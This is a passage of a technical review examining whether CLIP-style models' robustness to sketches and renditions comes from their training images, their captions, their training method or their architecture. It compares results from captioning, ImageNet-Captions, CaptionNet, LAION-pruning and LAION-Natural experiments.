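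| Judging statements about images (SNLI-VE), Singh and colleagues | Flickr30K | COCO | COCO, by 0.13 points |
| Finding the object a phrase describes (RefCOCO+), Chen and colleagues | COCO | COCO and Visual Genome | COCO and Visual Genome, by 2.02 points |
| Finding the image a caption describes, Chen and colleagues | Flickr30K | COCO and Visual Genome | Conceptual and SBU Captions, by 0.62 points |
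| Judging statements about pairs of images (NLVR²), Chen and colleagues | Web photographs | Conceptual and SBU Captions | COCO and Visual Genome, by 1.25 points |
| Captions rated by people, Sharma and colleagues | Flickr30K | COCO | Conceptual Captions, by 14.4 points |

The rule works for the first three tests and fails for the rest. COCO and Flickr30K both draw on Flickr, and Chen and colleagues had to remove 222 shared photographs from their training data. Yet people preferred the captions of the model trained on Conceptual Captions. An image's source is too crude a measure of what a test requires. To describe a cloister, a model needs the word "cloister", which COCO's annotators had little occasion to write, however similar the photographs. Specific words also help a model pick one image out of many, which may be why models trained on web data did slightly better at retrieval on Flickr30K.

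NLVR² is the hardest result to explain by coverage. Its sentences mostly describe the number and arrangement of objects, so precise captions may help more than a large vocabulary, but nobody has tested this. The 0.13-point difference on SNLI-VE is too small to support a conclusion. With ViLBERT, the gap on that task was over 6 points because pre-training on Conceptual Captions left the model worse off than no pre-training, which coverage does not explain.

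On this evidence, breadth helps when a test includes objects or words that the narrower corpus lacks, and the effect can be very large. The gain was 57 CIDEr points on nocaps, against a point or two on tasks built from COCO images. These scores use different scales, but the nocaps gain is also larger relative to its baseline. When the narrower corpus already covers the test, a close match and clean captions help more than another three million images. The two kinds of data can also complement each other, as UNITER's best result came from using both.

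### Captioning novel objects in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use nocaps to test captioners trained on COCO. *RORPCap* (2025), which proposes a captioner that retrieves phrases about objects and their relations, compares systems without large-scale caption pre-training. The earlier systems score 29.7 to 48.1 CIDEr points on out-of-domain images, close to the scores of COCO-trained captioners in 2018. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans and Environments* (2026) also trains a captioner on COCO and reports better results than earlier methods on familiar and novel objects.

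The nocaps benchmark stopped being difficult years ago for models that learn from web data. In 2021, the largest version of LEMON had a CIDEr score of 114.3 on the test images, compared with 85.3 for human captions. This doesn't mean its captions were better than people's, since CIDEr also ranked the winners of a 2015 captioning contest above human writers. A high score is also weak evidence that a current web-trained model can describe unfamiliar things, because objects missing from COCO, such as accordions and dolphins, are common on the web.

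## Experiments that keep the images and change the training method

In the captioning studies, each new corpus had different images and different captions, and usually more of both. Other experiments keep the images the same and change the training method. Suppose one model is trained on captions and another on class labels for the same images, and both perform equally well on sketches. Training on captions then cannot explain the first model's robustness, at least for those images. The explanation must be something the two models have in common, and the images are the obvious candidate.

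These experiments can rule out the training method as a cause of robustness, but they can't show which property of the images matters, because the images never change. Fang and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 2022 to explain CLIP's robustness.

### Captions for ImageNet

Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both class labels and text that people had written on the web. No dataset had both, so they recovered the original text for part of ImageNet, many of whose pictures came from Flickr. The 2012 version, which researchers normally train on, doesn't record where each picture came from, but a release from autumn 2011 lists web addresses for 14.2 million images. The researchers kept the Flickr images in the 2012 version's classes, which left 642,147. They then used duplicate-detection software to discard images missing from the 2012 training set, and removed about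 3% because of profanity in the text. The final dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images with the title, description and tags from their Flickr pages.

The text is typical of what photographers write. A picture labeled "payphone" is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and a picture of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck". The median caption has 17 words. The class name appears in the text for 94% of the images.

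Fang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 image encoder in two ways. The caption model learned from the Flickr text with CLIP's contrastive loss, and the label model learned to predict the class label. The caption model was much less accurate on ImageNet, so comparing the two directly would reveal little about robustness. The researchers therefore also trained label models on fractions of the images to get some that were about as accurate as the caption model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

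| Training text or labels | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr text | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Class labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Class labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Class labels | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| "A photo of a (class name)" | 100% | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

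On ImageNet, the caption model scores between the label models trained on 30% and 40% of the images. If captions made a model robust, the caption model should beat both on the shifted test sets, but it does so only on ObjectNet, where it leads the better one by 1.2 points. It falls between them on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, and does worse than both on sketches. None of these models comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

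The model in the bottom row was trained with the contrastive loss on sentences made from the class names instead of captions, so it had the same information as the label model. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher than the label model's, which means that the Flickr text, not the contrastive loss, had lowered the caption model's accuracy. But it did worse than the label model on all four shifted sets, by 4.2 points on ImageNet-R. Fang and colleagues treat the two as following the same trend. The loss may have a small effect, but that effect would put CLIP at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain CLIP's advantage.

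The caption model's text encoder was trained on fewer than half a million captions, which may have been too few for language to help. To test this, the researchers replaced it with OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and kept that encoder frozen. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

The images in ImageNet-Captions are nearly all photographs, so neither method had many sketches to learn from, and no choice of text encoder can fix that. Captions might still help a model use sketches when the training data contain them.

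### The same test on more varied images

YFCC-15M, the set of Flickr photographs with English text, is better suited to that question. CLIP models trained on it do have effective robustness compared with ImageNet-trained models. Fang and colleagues tried to match such a model with almost no language:

1. They started from a vision transformer that other researchers had trained on the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, an image-only method. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it. Its contrastive loss pulls the encodings of the two copies together and pushes those of other pictures away.
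2. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. If a caption named exactly one class, the picture received that label, and otherwise they dropped it. This left 1.69 million pictures, or 11.4% of the set.
3. They fine-tuned the transformer on these pictures as an ordinary classifier, in a single pass that gave each class equal weight.

The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

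The near-tie is more impressive than the figures suggest because the classifier's labels were crude. Forty-seven classes, including guinea pigs and French horns, had no pictures, while one class had 280,351. A second pass over the labelled pictures made the classifier worse. Most of its ability came from the SimCLR stage. In an early version of the experiment, a network with that stage reached 32.1%, compared with 5.7% for one without it.

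Fang and colleagues removed the text encoder and everything in the captions except the class names. The experiment still relied on language, because captions supplied the labels and the set contains only photographs with English text. The result therefore shows that a model can get CLIP's robustness from these images without learning from full captions, but does not establish whether captions are needed to assemble the images.

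### Prompts, contrastive losses and gaps in the evidence

One of the two remaining possible causes was the text prompts that CLIP uses at test time. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations, with up to 80 sentence templates, different class names and random words around the class name. Prompts raised effective robustness only when they severely reduced accuracy.

The other was the contrastive loss. If it made models robust by itself, image-only contrastive methods should also produce robust models. Three such methods, SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, had little or no effective robustness after pre-training on ImageNet. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture and uses no contrastive loss, had more effective robustness than these three but much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues call the source of the masked autoencoder's robustness an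 open question. The result is weak evidence that the training method can matter even when the images stay the same.

The experiments also cover a limited range of models. The CLIP models in the two main tests reached 31.5% and 37.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best model. The results apply to more accurate models only if the trends continue at higher accuracy. To compare captions with labels, the researchers trained ResNets on ImageNet-Captions and one vision transformer on YFCC. Their largest training set was 27 times smaller than OpenAI's, so they could not have noticed a benefit of captions that appears only at larger scale.

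### Interaction between method and data

A tie on one dataset also leaves a gap in the logic. Let R(m, d) be the accuracy under distribution shift of a model trained with method m on data d. Fang and colleagues found that captions and labels gave about the same R, after adjusting for standard accuracy, on two datasets. The method is irrelevant only if this holds for every dataset. Otherwise, the benefit of better data may depend on the method. To find out, one has to change both and compare the changes:

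$$I = \big[R(\text{captions}, d_2) - R(\text{captions}, d_1)\big] - \big[R(\text{labels}, d_2) - R(\text{labels}, d_1)\big]$$

If I is zero, moving from dataset d₁ to d₂ helps both methods equally. If I is large, method and data interact, so it makes little sense to attribute a separate share of the improvement to each.

*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compares CLIP training with ordinary classifiers whose labels came from words in the captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP on LAION and CC12M images, but always less robust on YFCC. A study that used only one of these corpora could therefore have found either method more robust, depending on the corpus.

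Feuer and colleagues built CaptionNet to make the comparison at higher accuracies, restricting the task to 100 ImageNet classes. They started with 124,000 ImageNet pictures that had both captions and human-checked labels, then added pictures from other sources and labeled them using their captions. In the table, "shifted" is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

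| Training images | Captions, standard | Captions, shifted | Labels, standard | Labels, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures of the 100 classes | 57.4 | 21.7 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| The same plus 454,000 LAION pictures of these classes | 58.3 | 31.7 | 81.1 | 43.8 |
| The same plus 375,000 YFCC pictures of these classes | 63.7 | 25.4 | 77.3 | 36.1 |
| The same plus 3.9 million YFCC pictures of all 1,000 classes | 69.8 | 32.7 | 55.3 | 17.9 |

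Adding the LAION pictures raised shifted accuracy by 10.0 points with captions and 10.5 with labels, so I is only −0.5. Standard accuracy hardly changed with either method. This closely fits the coverage explanation, since LAION contains many renditions and both methods seem to have learned from them. The smaller YFCC addition raised shifted accuracy by only 3.7 and 2.8 points.

The large YFCC addition had opposite effects on the two methods. Shifted accuracy rose by 11.0 points with captions and fell by 15.4 with labels, so I is 26.4. Nine-tenths of the added classes were not in the test, but the caption model still benefited from them, while the classifier did worse even on the standard test. Noisy labels probably explain much of the classifier's decline. Still, these figures alone would suggest that only the training method matters.

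In another comparison, Feuer and colleagues kept the method fixed and trained one CLIP model on about 14 million LAION image-caption pairs and another on about 15 million YFCC pairs. On the 100 classes, standard accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1% for the LAION model and 75.1% for the YFCC model, but under distribution shift the LAION model reached 52.3% and the YFCC model 42.7%. The captions differed as well as the images, but the LAION images in the table helped the label-trained classifier just as much, so the images are the more likely cause of the gap.

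The words in a caption also matter, though perhaps not for robustness. When Feuer and colleagues blanked out every word except the class names and the prompt, the caption model's standard accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% and its shifted accuracy fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The model had learned something about the tested classes from the other words, but the ratio between the two accuracies barely changed, so those words had helped by about the same proportion on ordinary and unfamiliar images. The result may differ with other data. Kempf and colleagues later found that CLIP beat label-trained classifiers on identical mixtures of image types.

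Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) extended their earlier work in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, training a ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million pictures. On the 100 test classes, it was about as accurate and as robust as OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, which had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Neither captions nor an enormous dataset is therefore necessary for this level of robustness. But the researchers had selected the pictures, many of them from LAION, specifically for those classes, so the classifier had dense coverage of a much narrower task than CLIP was trained for.

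The same study provides new evidence that architecture affects transfer. Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that architecture added little, but their comparison predates several newer designs. VGG-16, an old convolutional network, and VOLO, a recent transformer, were both trained only on ImageNet. On sketches, averaged over three sets of classes, VGG-16 scored 25.1% and VOLO 55.0%. Coverage can't explain this 30-point gap, because both networks were trained on the same images. Some of the gap reflects VOLO's higher accuracy in general, since Feuer and colleagues measured plain accuracy on the shifted sets rather than effective robustness. The two models also had different training recipes, which may account for part of the gap.

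In a more controlled test on about 1.2 million pictures, a ResNet-50 reached 65.5% under distribution shift, while a vision transformer of similar size reached only 46.4%. Yet vision transformers made up 60 of the 100 most robust models in a group of more than 650 finished ones. The usual interpretation is that transformers need more data before they overtake convolutional networks, so the effect of a model's design would again depend on its data.

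### When captions beat images alone

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable view of captions in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, with a different measure. They froze each trained encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its encodings on labelled pictures from twelve tasks, such as classifying aircraft, birds, cars or textures. A high score means the encodings contain useful information about many kinds of object. Because the classifier trains on pictures from each task, the score is a weaker measure of how well a model copes with an unexpected change of style.

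One study compared CLIP with SimCLR using the same images, the same ResNet-50 architecture, and the same cropping and recolouring. With the simpler alterations that CLIP normally uses, CLIP's average accuracy fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%, so comparing the two methods under those alterations would have greatly exaggerated the value of captions.

| Images | SimCLR, no captions | CLIP, one original caption | CLIP, other captions |
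|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 61.3 (five human captions per image) |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 57.8 (five machine-written captions) |
| Conceptual Captions, 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 58.8 (five machine paraphrases) |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 58.8 (five machine-written captions) |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.8 (one machine-written caption) |

SimCLR's average stays between 55.3 and 56.0 whichever corpus supplies the images. Conceptual Captions and YFCC have a wider range of images than COCO, but this did not help image-only training at these sizes. CLIP's average varies from 34.7 to 61.8, depending on the captions and the number of pairs. On this measure, the text mattered far more than the choice of images, which is almost the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found for robustness.

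With fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC, training with captions (CLIP) produced worse encodings than training on images alone (SimCLR). Above those sizes CLIP did better, and giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap.

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the different thresholds to two properties of the captions. The first is how well a caption describes its picture. People who post a photograph seldom describe what it shows, so Flickr titles are poor descriptions. The researchers used BLIP, a captioning model, to score how well the text matched the images. COCO scored highest and YFCC lowest. By their estimate, one COCO pair is worth two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. When BLIP wrote new captions for 100,000 YFCC images, one per image, CLIP's average rose from 34.7 to 54.8 with the pictures unchanged.

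The second property is how much captions vary in wording and focus. To isolate it, the researchers generated artificial captions from COCO's object labels. CLIP averaged 59.2 when trained on captions that named every object and always used the same word for each. It averaged 56.6 when the captions used random synonyms and left some objects out. With five of these inconsistent captions per image to draw from, it reached 58.9, recovering most of the loss.

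These results complicate the comparison of Conceptual Captions with COCO. Conceptual Captions has a broader range of images, but its captions are less descriptive and more varied, and training on a small sample of it works less well than training without captions. Its size can make up for this. If a study changes the corpus and finds no gain from breadth, worse captions may have cancelled a real benefit from the images.

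An earlier study, *Does language help generalization in vision models?* (Devillers, Choksi and colleagues, 2021), tested already-trained ResNet-50 models on six image datasets, including handwritten digits and bird species. The tests included learning from a few examples, grouping images without labels and resisting deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. CLIP and three other models trained with language did no better than image-only ones. BiT-M, which had trained on 14 million labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet, did best overall.

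Santurkar and colleagues object that the models differed in both data and objective. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, two of the other models trained with language used only COCO's 120,000 images, and BiT-M was trained on human labels. The study they criticize shows that training with language does not guarantee better encodings, but it can't isolate what language contributes. BiT-M's large lead on the bird dataset does fit the coverage explanation, because those bird species are among its training labels.

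### Architecture and objective in models that combine image and text

ViLBERT, UNITER and similar models let image and caption interact inside the network through attention, which lets each part of the input draw on other parts. CLIP keeps the two separate until the final comparison. To measure how much this interaction matters, Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, trained several designs on the same 2.7 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They then tested how well each design could find the Flickr30K photograph that a caption describes, without fine-tuning.

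The model with attention between image and text ranked the right photograph first for 41.9% of captions. A version with the same number of parameters and the same losses, but without that attention, did so for 16.9%. A simpler model, which used a contrastive loss and compared a summary of the image with a summary of the text, reached 25.4%. A model with only one layer of attention between image and text reached 37.2%. All the models were trained on the same pairs, so data coverage does not explain these differences.

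The effect of the contrastive loss depended on the architecture. In the model without attention between image and text, replacing a simple match-or-mismatch loss with the contrastive loss raised the score from 15.0% to 19.7%. In the model with one layer of such attention, the same change lowered the score from 37.3% to 35.7%. The number of mismatched captions per image may explain part of this difference, because memory limits allowed only 32 for the model with attention, compared with 1,024 for the model without it. But the model without attention still improved to 17.9% when it used only 32.

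Hendricks and colleagues also changed only the text. They trained on COCO's images with either COCO's captions or Localized Narratives, which are transcribed spoken descriptions. The captions gave substantially better retrieval. To see why, they trained a language model on each set of texts and measured how well it predicted the test captions. The one trained on COCO's captions did best. A corpus can therefore match a test's images and still give worse retrieval because its language is different.

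Among models that all have attention between image and text, architecture matters much less. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) compares five of them, including ViLBERT, VisualBERT and UNITER, whose published scores came from training on different data. After pre-training on the same 2.77 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with the same objectives and settings, the five models scored between 67.1% and 68.8% on VQA 2.0. On several tasks, changing only the random starting point of pre-training could change a model's score by more than a point. The study attributes most of the differences in published scores to training data and settings.

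Some differences in performance remained. VisualBERT, VL-BERT and UNITER differed only in how they presented words and image regions to the network. VisualBERT, which left out the position of each region, scored 69.7% on RefCOCO+, where a model must find the object that a phrase describes. UNITER scored 71.9%. On slightly altered NLVR² examples whose correct answer had changed, the stronger models dropped to about the level of the weakest, so their lead on the ordinary test had apparently come from regularities in that test.

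The two studies are compatible. A network that cannot combine image and text until the very end does much worse on tasks like these, while further refinements add a point or two. Neither study tested sketches or paintings, and both mostly relied on a ready-made object detector to process the images, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar image domains.

### Learning from web images without captions

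The experiments of 2022 left open whether captions become more useful with billions of images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINOv2 on the same two billion web images from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data. DINOv2 learns from images alone, by training a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. The researchers connected each trained encoder to the same language model, trained each combination on the same questions, and tested it on 16 question-answering benchmarks.

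Small CLIP encoders did better than small image-only ones. But CLIP mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while the image-only encoders kept improving and overtook it on average from 5 billion. DINOv2 encoders trained only on ImageNet did worse than those trained on MetaCLIP and did not improve with size. The training method was the same, so the difference comes from the data, though MetaCLIP is both far larger and more varied than ImageNet.

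Captions kept their clearest advantage in reading text and charts within images. At 2 billion parameters, CLIP scored 36.1 on these tasks and the image-only encoder 26.8. Fan and colleagues then filtered the training images and kept the image-only method unchanged:

| Encoder with 2 billion parameters | Share of images kept | All tasks | General questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
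| CLIP | 100% | 53.0 | 72.2 | 36.1 |
| Image-only | 100% | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.8 |
| Image-only, pictures containing text | 50.3% | 53.4 | 73.0 | 33.2 |
| Image-only, charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 53.7 | 70.7 | 40.4 |

Every image-only run used two billion training examples, with repeats where the filtered set was smaller. Because the method and the amount of training stayed the same, the 13.6-point gain on text and charts comes from the kind of image. This is unusually direct evidence that coverage affects performance. It does not show that images matter more than captions at every task, because nobody trained a CLIP model on the filtered sets, and CLIP might have gained as much.

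The experiment also still involved language. The encoders learned without it, but the combined models then learned to answer questions with a language model's help. Text also influenced which images the encoders saw, because OpenAI's recipe, which MetaCLIP reproduces, selects images by the words in their captions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested distribution shift itself in a smaller study, *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same 10 million web images. With linear classifiers on top, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. CLIP was far better at identifying car models (74.7% to DINO's 54.1%) and moderately better at identifying bird species. Web captions often name car models and bird species, which would give CLIP information that is hard to get from the images alone.

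Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data determines robustness. But both models in their controlled comparison had the same amount of data, so the result supports only the claim that language made no difference. The models tied on ImageNetV2, the mildest of the usual shifts, and it is unknown whether they would still tie on sketches or paintings.

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) cites both 2025 studies. One found that image-only encoders can match CLIP-style ones at scale, while the other, a smaller experiment, found that captions improved the recognition of fine categories and of text. Captions may help models learn some things faster than they would from images alone. The filtering experiment supports this explanation for text and charts, but it remains a guess for car models.

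*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) suggests that the training method may still affect transfer. It adds guidance from a language model to ordinary training on labels. In one version, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 10.59% to 14.95%. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the standard task, also rose, from 58.73% to 65.63%, so the guidance may have improved classification in general rather than transfer in particular. Because accuracy on ImageNet-R stayed below 15%, the result is also weak evidence about stronger models.

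*CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's transformers with Mamba, a newer architecture, and trains on CC12M. Its best version averaged 35.2% over five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best transformer. On ImageNet-O, it also beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger, which the paper presents as evidence that architecture can matter more than data scale. But ImageNet-O tests whether a model can detect objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is a different skill from recognising a drawing of a familiar object. The 2-point average gain is also small compared with the nearly 10-point gap between CLIP models trained on LAION and YFCC.

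A tie between methods can also be misleading, because a badly tuned method can hide a real difference. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares models that have a separate image encoder with models that feed image patches straight into the language model. Shukor and colleagues had found in 2025 that the design without an encoder was as good or slightly better. In the new experiments, the models with an encoder did better, by 4.8 points on average in one comparison where the two designs had the same averaged training loss. When the researchers slowed the encoder's learning, most or all of this lead disappeared. They suggest that the earlier tie may have come from an under-trained encoder, or from relying on an averaged loss that hid the encoder's benefit.

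## Experiments that remove images from the training set

Comparing whole corpora or training methods can suggest that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, but it can't show which images matter. To test this more directly, researchers remove the training images that resemble those in a test set, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and measure how much accuracy falls on that test set. If coverage explains CLIP's skill with sketches, removing sketch-like images should cause a large drop in accuracy on sketches.

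The hard part of these experiments is deciding which images to remove. Two studies by largely the same researchers removed different images and reached conclusions that seem contradictory. In 2023, they concluded that CLIP's performance did not come mainly from training images similar to the test images. In 2024, they concluded that its performance on drawings and paintings came largely from training on drawings and paintings.

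### Removing near-copies of the test images

For the first experiment in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and their co-authors started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. They compared two images by encoding both with a CLIP model and calculating the cosine similarity of the encodings, which is 1 when the encodings point in the same direction. Pairs with a high score tend to share both subject and style.

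CLIP recognised about 35% of the test sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in LAION. This correlation may arise because typical-looking sketches are both common on the web and easy to recognise. To test this, the researchers removed 50, 100 or 150 million of the 200 million training images and retrained the model. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell much faster when they removed the images closest to that test than when they removed images at random. Removing the most distant images barely affected accuracy. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to six test sets averaged 50.7% accuracy on them, the same as a model trained on all 200 million.

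To check whether the closest images were simply the best training material for any purpose, the researchers tested the same models on two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN. In several cases the pattern reversed, and removing the images closest to the ImageNet tests raised accuracy on the digits.

These cuts were too large to isolate near-copies, so the main experiment used ImageNet as a yardstick. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do badly on sketches. If LAION contained nothing closer to the test sketches than ImageNet does, and CLIP still did well, closeness could not be the main reason. The rule was to remove a LAION image x whenever, for some test image t,

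$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to the data, with captions of the form "a photo of a (class name)". This made the distance from each test image to its nearest training image exactly the same for CLIP as for an ImageNet classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Test images with a closer match in LAION-200M than in ImageNet | LAION images removed for this test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after pruning for all six tests |
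|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 15% | 377,000 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 35% | 274,000 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 46% | 139,000 | 23.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| ObjectNet | 62% | 266,000 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 87% | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 97% | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 | 44.1 |

On each of the four sets of photographs, pruning for that test alone removed few images and changed accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy fell more on ImageNet-R (3.4 points) and ImageNet-Sketch (5.4 points), but most of it remained. According to the researchers, an ImageNet-trained classifier with the same standard accuracy should score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Pruning therefore reduced CLIP's lead over such a classifier from about 36 points to about 31, so the removed images accounted for roughly 15% of the lead. Pruning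 had a similar effect when the added ImageNet pictures were left out, lowering accuracy on sketches from 48.6% to 43.2%.

The pruned data still contained many sketches. The rule removed a sketch only if it was more similar to some test image than any ImageNet picture was. Sketches of other things stayed, and many sketches of the same animals in other poses probably did too. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, the data still had 8.9 million images with a similarity above 90% of the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

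The researchers said they had not measured performance on an unseen domain, which would require a classifier that could find every sketch. They doubted that anyone could define "sketch" precisely and asked, for example, whether it should include tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

### Removing renditions altogether

A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built such a classifier. They labelled 19,000 LAION-200M images by hand, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, including some high-quality computer graphics. Images with flat or simplified texture, such as most sketches, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. Images that mixed the two or fitted neither counted as ambiguous. This group included images of a tattoo on a clearly visible back, and the researchers avoided the tattoo problem by setting such images aside.

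They trained two classifiers on 13,000 of these labels, one to find natural images and one to find renditions. At the strict setting, 98% of the validation images accepted by the first classifier were natural, but it found only 41% of the natural images. Applied to LAION-200M, the two classifiers produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. About 127 million images were in neither.

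The researchers trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and three others on datasets of the same size. LAION-Rand-57M is a random sample of LAION-200M, of which an estimated 7.9% to 13.9% are renditions. LAION-Mix-13M and LAION-Mix-16M are copies of LAION-Natural with 13 million and 16 million images, respectively, replaced by renditions. The next table gives average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The cleaned tests contain only images that the classifiers confidently assigned to the right domain.

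| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Rand-57M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Mix-13M | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Mix-16M | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |

On the cleaned tests, LAION-Natural, the model trained without renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, though it was slightly better on photographs. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Cleaning the rendition tests lowered LAION-Natural's score by 4 points and barely affected the others, so stray photographs in the original tests had inflated its score.

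To see whether the gap depends on scale, Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller datasets, down to 4 million images. They reported a ratio called relative corrected accuracy:

$$\text{relative corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on } n \text{ natural images}}{\text{accuracy after training on } n \text{ random LAION images}}$$

At 57 million images, the ratio of the averages in the table is 39.7 / 37.0 = 1.07 for photographs and 17.8 / 39.6 = 0.45 for renditions. On the individual cleaned tests, the ratio was around 1 or above for photographs and about 0.4 for most sets of renditions, and it hardly changed between 4 and 57 million images. Adding more photographs alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap, although OpenAI's training set was seven times as large as the largest one here.

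Models trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as models trained on LAION-200M on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but far less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where they were much closer to ImageNet classifiers. Renditions in the training data therefore explain most of CLIP's advantage on renditions but none of its advantage on unusual photographs. LAION's photographs may cover more poses and settings than ImageNet's, but testing that would require removing those photographs, which neither study did.

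Training on photographs also taught the model something about renditions, since its 17.8% accuracy on them is far above chance, which is below 1% with hundreds of classes. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to sets of natural images, models that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Learning what dogs look like in photographs therefore helps a model recognize drawn dogs, but training on drawings helps much more per image.

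### Why the two results are compatible

At their strict setting, the 2024 classifiers found 15.7 million renditions in LAION-200M and about 12 million in the version pruned for all six tests, so the earlier pruning had removed only about a quarter of them. By the same measure, LAION-Rand-57M contains about 4.5 million renditions, and the model trained on it still scored 39.6% on rendition tests. The pruned collection had more than twice as many, so CLIP's small loss in 2023 is about what one would expect if the coverage explanation is correct.

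The first experiment therefore removed near-copies, which had contributed a few points, and the second removed nearly the whole domain, which had contributed over 20 points. The pruning study's broader interpretation was that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise far beyond that data. The later results directly contradict this for renditions.

The two studies don't show how CLIP recognised sketched dogs after the first pruning. It may have learned from other sketched dogs that remained in the training set, or it may have combined photographed dogs with sketches of other animals. Removing every rendition makes both impossible, so it doesn't show which one CLIP used.

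### What else left with the renditions

Filtering out renditions may also change other properties of the data, which could confound the results. On a separate test set, 95% of the images the classifier accepted as natural were natural, compared with 98% on the validation set, so perhaps 1 to 3 million images in LAION-Natural don't belong there. If some of them are renditions, they may have raised the model's score on renditions, in which case a perfect filter would have produced a larger drop. Labelling errors seem to matter little. When two more people relabelled the 3,000 test images, the majority label matched the original for 93% of them, and the classifiers' precision hardly changed.

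The estimated share of renditions in LAION is less certain. The upper figure of 13.9% comes from running the classifiers at their ordinary settings. But 26% of the 19,000 hand-labelled images were renditions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe those images as randomly chosen, so the true share may be higher than both estimates. This uncertainty affects any estimate of how many renditions CLIP needs, but not the comparison between LAION-Natural and the random sample.

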